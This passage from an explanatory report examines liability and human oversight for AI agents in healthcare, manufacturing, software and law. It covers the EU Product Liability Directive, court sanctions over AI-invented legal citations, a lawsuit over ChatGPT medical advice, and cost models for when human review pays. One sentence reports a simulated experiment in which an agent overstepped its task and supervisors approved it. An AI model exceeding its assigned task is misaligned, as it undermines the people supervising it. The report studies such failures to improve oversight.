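Under the Directive, software is a product whether it runs on a machine or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm, and for defects that arise later through software updates under its control. Warnings don't make a defective product safe, and a machine maker has to allow for users' foreseeable lapses of concentration. An instruction to "supervise the agent at all times" is therefore not enough to protect a manufacturer from liability.

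An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can then try to disprove it.

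The Directive would also help an operator when several companies blame one another for the same damage. If more than one is liable, she can recover the full amount from any of them, and the company that pays can seek contributions from the others. An integrator that substantially modifies a machine without the original maker's consent also counts as a manufacturer. Contract terms can't limit what these companies owe an injured person.

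| Harm | Can the injured party use the Directive? |
|---|---|
| The patient's bleed | Yes, if a defect in the agent caused it |
| The operator's burn | Yes, if a defect in the machine or software caused it |
| The ruined batch of housings | No, because the plant is a company and uses the housings only for business |
| The supermarket's overpayment | No, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial |

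The change therefore matters most for physical injuries and much less for knowledge work. It also leaves malpractice and other fault-based claims to national law. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive in 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud (2026) in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*.

Products already on the market stay under the old rules, so the two regimes will run side by side for some time (Eversheds Sutherland, *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). A substantial modification after the deadline can bring an older product under the new rules, which is more likely to happen with agents that their developers keep changing.

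Many countries were also slow to prepare. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had adopted its national law by June 2026, while ten other countries had published drafts. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government said it would meet the deadline. Private parties generally can't enforce a directive directly against each other, so a patient in a country without the new law might have to rely on the old one. Judges would interpret the old law in line with the Directive as far as they could.

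The United Kingdom may follow, as its Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI systems as products under strict liability. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that the final report is not due until late 2027, after which the government would decide whether to legislate.

### What has happened after real errors

The clearest outcomes come from law. By June 2026, the French lawyer Damien Charlotin had compiled a database of 1,600 court documents from 35 countries with AI hallucinations, such as invented cases. The US accounted for 1,116 of them, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The database relies on people reporting these errors, so it can't show how often they occur.

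National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes an American trademark case in which a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. After he filed more false citations, the judge found bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a decision on the merits. In October 2026 the court also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The client could sue him for malpractice, but might have to prove that it would otherwise have done better in the case.

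In December 2025 an Illinois court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000 over false citations. The partner had used ChatGPT, and two layers of human review failed partly because each lawyer relied on the other. The partner knew that other partners would review her work, and the lead lawyer didn't consider checking the cases part of his final review. The firm had earlier required lawyers to get permission from its leadership and IT department to use AI in briefs, but by then it required only that the lawyer using AI review the output meticulously, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*.

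These lawyers chose the tool, could have looked up the cases and had a clear duty to do so, so they were not in a moral crumple zone. The Illinois court also gave the organisation the larger fine. The lawyers used AI mainly to write and check documents, which they then filed themselves, so these rulings don't show how a court would treat a lawyer whose agent filed a document within limits that the firm had approved.

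In consulting, a client has recovered money without going to court. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 for a government report on welfare compliance. The report cited research that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, and the firm disclosed that it had used a language model for part of the work. A university researcher, not the firm or the client, first reported the errors. The government department said the report's recommendations still stood, which may explain why it accepted a partial refund.

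Decisions or settlements over harm caused by agents in clinics and factories are hard to find. Injury claims often settle privately, so early cases may leave little public record. In a related case over a consumer chatbot, Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI in California in July 2026. According to his lawsuit, described in Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), ChatGPT told him to limit his movement and stay at home when he had dizzy spells, and later said that tenderness in his groin was probably not dangerous. The next day he went into hospital with blood clots in his lungs that nearly killed him. Doctors said that his lack of movement had probably caused the clots, according to the lawsuit. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care.

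*OpenAI faces mounting lawsuits, state scrutiny over ChatGPT Health*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Winters accuses OpenAI of negligence, defective design and the unlicensed practice of medicine. No clinician was involved between the chatbot and the patient, so the claim is directly against the developer. A ruling could clarify whether a developer owes duties like those of a manufacturer or a professional. It would offer less guidance on hospital agents, because their developers can blame the clinicians and managers who set the agents' limits.

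### Harm that nobody could foresee or prevent

Some harms may be nobody's fault. People deserve blame only for what they could have foreseen or prevented, and an AI agent that chooses its own steps may do something that neither its developer nor its user could have predicted. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap. One could argue that nobody should have to answer for such a harm, because it is unfair to make people suffer for bad luck.

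The premise about blame is plausible, but fewer harms fall into the gap than it might seem, because people are often to blame for ignoring a type of risk even if they couldn't foresee the particular accident. The hospital could not have predicted that the agent would renew apixaban for this patient in June, but it could easily have predicted that some patients would have test results elsewhere, and it could have required a recent result before any renewal.

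The conclusion also depends on confusing blame with payment. Strict liability makes a company pay without implying that it behaved badly. The main argument for it is that the company profits from the product, knows most about it and can spread the cost of accidents across its customers through prices or insurance. The injured patient has none of these advantages and had no more power to prevent the harm than the company did, yet she bears the whole loss if nobody compensates her.

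Strict liability can discourage the use of a safer system. Suppose clinicians who renew prescriptions injure 10 in every 100,000 patients, and 4 of those 10 can prove negligence. An agent doing the same work injures only 6, but all 6 can show that a defect in the agent caused their injury. The agent's developer would compensate more people than the clinicians did, even though its product prevented four injuries. This is partly because six of the patients injured by clinicians received no compensation. Compensating patients on the same terms, whether a clinician or an agent renewed the drug, would be fairer than exempting the developer from liability.

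The EU Directive accepts part of the argument from foresight. A company escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. Countries may remove this defence for some types of product. It is unclear how the defence will apply to agents. A developer might say that nobody could have discovered the particular fault, and an injured patient might answer that everyone knew such agents can behave unexpectedly. Courts will have to decide how specifically to define the defect when judging whether it could have been discovered.

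Responsibility can also come with a role. An audit partner, for example, may have to explain a colleague's mistake. This is useful in practice because the person in the role knows in advance that she will have to answer, so she has a reason to prepare. The arrangement is fair only if she accepted the role freely and has the power, time and information to carry it out. Giving a ward nurse the title of "AI supervisor" without the right to switch the agent off would create a moral crumple zone.

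In the apixaban example, the physicians who wrote the January protocol should therefore have to explain why it didn't require a recent kidney test, and they deserve blame if the omission was careless. The hospital or the developer should compensate the patient even if the omission wasn't careless. The physician on duty in June neither set the limits nor saw the case, so that physician should not take the blame.

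## Why the sectors differ

Factories let controllers run stamping presses without anyone approving each stroke, and experienced software developers often let a coding agent work without approving its actions. But in Utah, physicians were still approving every renewal by Doctronic's system seven months into the partnership. These differences could be explained by how serious and reversible the harm is, how easily someone can check the output, how fast the process runs, and who has legal authority to decide.

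### Severity and reversibility of harm

If harm explains the differences, people should delegate less when a mistake would be worse or harder to undo. Software is a good place to test this because the same developer, under the same laws, decides about both harmless and dangerous actions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to approve requests for read-only access than other requests. 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 23.4% said they would never allow it.

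*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found similar caution in 20 case studies of agents in use or on trial. One team's agent diagnosed faults in live computer systems and could write bug reports for engineers, but it could not change the systems.

But people may be less careful than they say. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When the agent overstepped its task, they had usually approved the action explicitly.

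Severity also fails to explain why some of the most dangerous decisions are made without human approval. A press's light curtain protects people's hands, and a wrong insulin dose from UpDoc could kill a patient, yet no person approves each action either system takes. High stakes call for strong safeguards, but human approval is only one option. In both cases, people limited what the system could do and gathered evidence that it worked before delegating the decision to it.

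### Ease of checking the output

A second possibility is that people delegate more when they can quickly tell whether the result is right. The main evidence comes from software. *Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviews 92 studies of agents across software development, from collecting requirements to maintaining finished products, and concludes that checkable output is the main thing that enables companies to adopt agents. Testing, which gives a clear pass or fail, had the most industrial studies, at 5 of the 18 on that topic. None of the 7 studies on requirements analysis were industrial, and no program can determine whether a list of requirements captures what a customer wants.

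These counts give the conclusion limited support. Only 13 of the 92 studies had an industrial setting. None of the 12 coding studies did, even though compilers and tests can check code. Design is harder to check automatically, yet 1 of its 3 studies had an industrial setting. The researchers suggest that companies' code contains old systems and undocumented constraints that academic benchmarks leave out. They also excluded non-academic reports, where companies often describe new practices first, so the lack of industrial coding studies doesn't mean that companies avoid coding agents.

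The same three researchers interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies for *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026). In regular production work, seven companies used AI only as an assistant, four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and one coordinated several agents. Two practitioners said that for complex or unusual tasks, writing code from scratch was faster than checking generated code line by line. Tests caught some faults but couldn't establish that the code did what the company intended, so people still had to review it. This became harder as agents produced more code.

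Both studies are about software development, so applying their conclusion to a production line is an inference. Two engineering projects suggest how it might apply. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) argues that engineers can review a factory simulation as a configuration and a 3D scene if an agent assembles it from verified parts. If the agent writes new code instead, they have to read every line. A company can therefore make an agent's output easier to check by choosing what form to ask for.

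A quick check is useful only if it tests the right thing. *AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) presents an agent that recommends laser settings for 3D printing in steel. Fixed software outside the language model keeps the settings within a tested range and discards any that it predicts will cause defects. These predictions matched detailed simulations in 94.3% of 279 cases, but the researchers have not yet compared them with printed metal.

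Companies also deploy agents whose work is hard to check. Pan and colleagues describe one that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval for treatment. Its developers may learn of a mistake only later, through a financial loss or a delay for the patient, so they limited how much they delegated to it. They fixed the order of its main steps, sent outputs with low confidence scores to experts and had experts check a random sample of the rest.

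### Speed of the process

With conventional automation, people delegate processes that run too fast for them to follow, as we would expect if speed were the explanation. Nobody could approve each stroke of a press or each order from high-speed trading software.

The speed of the work is a poor explanation for why the sectors differ in human agency under AI agents. In Pan and colleagues' survey of deployed agents, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, and only 5 of the 20 case studies needed real-time responses. The fastest factory processes are among the least suitable for agents because, as Zhang describes, agents' response times are unpredictable.

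The amount of work seems to matter more than how quickly it is done. A prescription renewal can usually wait an hour, but 2,000 of them take up a good part of a physician's year. Pan and colleagues similarly found that slow agents were useful where staff were scarce and the task was secondary to their main job, as insurance paperwork is for clinicians.

### Legal authority

The law probably limits delegation most where it reserves a decision for a licensed professional. Doctronic, for example, needed a waiver from Utah for prescribing, while a developer generally needs no regulator's permission to let an agent edit code.

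But companies also restrict agents in work that requires no licence. Pan and colleagues surveyed deployed agents, mostly from finance, technology and corporate services, and found that 68% took no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Technical performance, including reliability, was the top development priority for 38% of practitioners, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Companies were apparently restricting their agents more because they didn't yet trust them to work than because the law required it.

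Legal authority is also partly a result of the other factors. Legislators reserve prescribing for clinicians largely because a bad prescription can injure someone who has no way of checking it. But once the law exists, even an agent that became safer than physicians at renewing prescriptions would have no authority to renew them until someone changed or waived the rules.

### When review is worth its cost

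Severity and ease of checking explain more of these cases than speed or law, and a simple rule combines them. Having a person review an action pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the agent has made an error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss she avoids by catching it, and c is the cost of the review, including any delay.

Suppose a clinic's agent gets 1% of prescription renewals wrong, a physician catches 60% of the errors, and each error she catches saves $20,000 in harm and treatment. Her review is worth 0.01 × 0.6 × $20,000 = $120 per renewal, so it is well worth doing if it costs $15. If she grows tired or complacent and catches only 5% of the errors, the same review is worth $10, which is less than it costs. The table applies the rule to the press and software examples. All the figures are invented.

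| Action and reviewer | p | d | L | Value of review | c | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal, attentive physician | 0.01 | 0.60 | $20,000 | $120 | $15 | Yes |
| Renewal, inattentive physician | 0.01 | 0.05 | $20,000 | $10 | $15 | No |
| New press schedule, no order late | 0.05 | 0.50 | $400 | $10 | $60 | No |
| New press schedule, an order late | 0.05 | 0.50 | $10,000 | $250 | $60 | Yes |
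| Reversible software change, developer | 0.10 | 0.40 | $300 | $12 | $40 | No |
| Reversible software change, automatic test | 0.10 | 0.80 | $300 | $24 | $1 | Yes |

The press figures justify the plant's policy of asking for the planner's approval only when an order would ship late. Most of the $60 is the cost of leaving presses idle while she decides. In the software example, the error rate is ten times that of the renewals, yet a developer's review costs more than it saves because she can undo a bad change cheaply. A $1 test, however, saves more than it costs. Easy checking thus encourages delegation by replacing an expensive human check with a cheap automatic one.

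When review costs more than it is worth, the clinic still has alternatives to letting the agent act alone. Each unreviewed renewal in the example has an expected loss of 0.01 × $20,000 = $200, so the clinic might do better not to use the agent at all. It could also try to restore the physician's attention, since review is worth more than $15 if she catches more than 7.5% of the errors.

The value of d can change without anyone noticing. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking the time spent on each case. If cases arrive too fast, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

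Reviewers may also have less to lose than their employers. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs the chance and consequences of an AI error against the effort of checking and, if necessary, redoing the work. Suppose a bad renewal costs the clinic $20,000 but costs the physician only the equivalent of $1,000. The review is then worth $120 to the clinic and 0.01 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $6 to her. If the $15 cost of the review is her own time and effort, she has no selfish reason to check carefully, even if she knows exactly how accurate the agent is.

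In Huang and colleagues' model, small differences in ability can also have large effects. A worker who is only slightly worse than a colleague at spotting errors may hand the whole task to the AI and accept the output unread, while the colleague checks it. This result is mathematical, not observed in real workplaces, but it suggests that careful review could end abruptly rather than gradually.

The simple rule treats each action separately, although one unreviewed error can cause others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, the expected cost per action is

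T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

where h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action and β measures how strongly errors spread. If errors don't spread (β = 0), the cheapest policy is to review everything when h exceeds c and nothing when it doesn't. If they do spread, and h is less than c, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (c − h) ÷ 2βh, up to a maximum of 1. For example, with c = $15, h = $5 and β = 1.25, it is 0.8, so the company should review a fifth of the actions even though reviewing any one of them would seem too expensive. However, the formula assumes that reviewers catch every error, so it overstates the benefit when d is low.

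### Proving that an error rate is low enough

A company often doesn't know p. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a method for deciding which answers an AI system may release without review. One model answers a question, and a second scores the answer and suggests corrections. The first model can then retry up to a set number of times. The system releases the first answer that scores above a threshold and sends the question to an expert if none does.

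Before the company uses the system, experts mark a sample of passing answers right or wrong. The method tests many combinations of threshold and maximum number of attempts, and keeps only those whose error rate is convincingly below the company's tolerance. It then chooses the one that releases the most answers. If no combination qualifies, experts handle every question. The statistical guarantee limits the chance of choosing a combination whose error rate exceeds the tolerance, which Cho and Sun set at 10%.

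A test of the method used 8,495 questions about financial reports, with a tolerance of 5% wrong answers. The average share of questions answered without review rose from 2.50% after 1,000 evaluations to 24.17% after 5,000, and about 1.20% of released answers were wrong. In each repetition, the method either approved a rule that released 25% of answers or approved nothing. With the same AI, it approved the rule in 3 of 30 repetitions with 1,000 evaluations and in 29 of 30 with 5,000, because the extra evaluations provided enough evidence.

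The AI's own confidence was a poor substitute for this evidence. When Cho and Sun released answers after five consecutive confidence scores of at least 0.95, the system handled 76.9% of questions, but 5.72% of its answers were wrong.

Collecting this evidence is expensive, though. If each evaluation costs as much as the review it later saves, a company that pays for 5,000 evaluations to automate a quarter of its questions must process 20,000 questions to break even. The guarantee also depends on both models staying the same, so updating either one could mean repeating the evaluations. The test mostly used benchmark answers and a corrected grading program in place of working experts, whose judgements might be less consistent.

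Cho and Sun's method limits how often released answers are wrong, while the simple rule also accounts for how much each error costs. With an error rate of 1.2%, the expected loss is $1.20 per answer if each error costs $100, but $240 if each costs $20,000. A hospital would therefore need a much stricter tolerance for prescriptions than a bank might accept for routine questions about its reports. A stricter tolerance takes more evidence, because halving the gap between the true error rate and the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of evaluations needed. On a harder set of 1,676 questions, 800 evaluations were enough to approve a rule in 22 of 30 repetitions at a 10% tolerance, but in none at 5%.

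Factories could use a similar arrangement. In *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026), a group of agents recommends corrections for computer-controlled machining. A critic agent checks whether each recommendation is physically plausible and within safety limits, and escalates it to a person if it can't verify enough. A plant would need to compare the critic's judgements with those of experienced machinists, or with measurements of finished parts, before letting the critic's approval replace a person's.

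### What the calculations leave out

Neither the simple rule nor Cho and Sun's method accounts for consent. A patient may want a physician to review her prescription even if the review doesn't make an error less likely. The clinic could offer her the choice, but it can't calculate her answer from p, d, L and c.

An average error rate can also hide unfairness. An agent that gets 1% of renewals wrong overall might get 0.5% wrong for patients with complete records and 5.5% wrong for the tenth of patients whose records are scattered between hospitals. The clinic could calculate p separately for each group, but it would still have to decide how large a difference is acceptable. If it estimated L from lost earnings, it would also give less protection to poorer patients, because their injuries would cost less by that measure.

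Review has benefits beyond the errors it catches. A junior developer who reads an agent's changes may learn how the system works and be a better reviewer next year. Under the rule, the half hour she spends reviewing would count only as a cost. An employer could add the value of training to the calculation, but it would be very hard to estimate.

Finally, someone has to answer for the result. A court or a grieving family may want to hear from a person who considered the case, and they are unlikely to be satisfied with the explanation that review would have cost $5 more than it saved. Cho and Sun leave authorisation, accountability and human oversight to future research.

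### Differences within a sector

Sector isn't one of the rule's four quantities, and all four vary widely within each sector. When a hospital agent books routine scans, staff can see a double booking on the calendar and fix it with a few phone calls, and no licensing law reserves the task for physicians. In these respects, the agent is more like the one that reschedules presses than the one that renews apixaban. But postponing an urgent cancer scan could do more harm than a bad renewal, so even "hospital scheduling" may be too broad a category for one degree of delegation.

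Software varies just as much. For *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) held group interviews with ten senior engineers from four companies that make embedded software, which is built into cars, machinery and other equipment. This software may have to meet safety standards that call for a traceable, repeatable development process, but a language model can give different results for the same request. Manufacturers may also have to reproduce their work more than ten years later, and one engineer pointed out that they could archive a ten-year-old compiler "but not the LLM".

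This problem is partly avoidable. Once an agent has written a program, the code no longer changes, and engineers can test it like code written by a person. But tests may not show whether it meets every safety requirement. One safety-regulated company in *Agentic AI in Industry* required two people to review code. The engineers in Sun and Staron's study thought human review was essential for safety-critical software but were willing to reduce it for documentation, test generation and versions that would never reach a customer, so the degree of delegation they described varied within one company and sometimes within one product.

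Tasks within a sector probably differ more than typical tasks from different sectors do, at least in the features that determine whether human review is worthwhile. The sector still matters because it affects which decisions the law reserves for professionals and who pays for mistakes. To separate the effects of task and sector, researchers could study scheduling agents in hospitals, factories and law firms, and compare bookings in which errors would be equally serious and equally hard to spot. If hospitals still required far more approvals for these bookings, the cause would have to be something about hospitals, such as their rules or habits, rather than the task.
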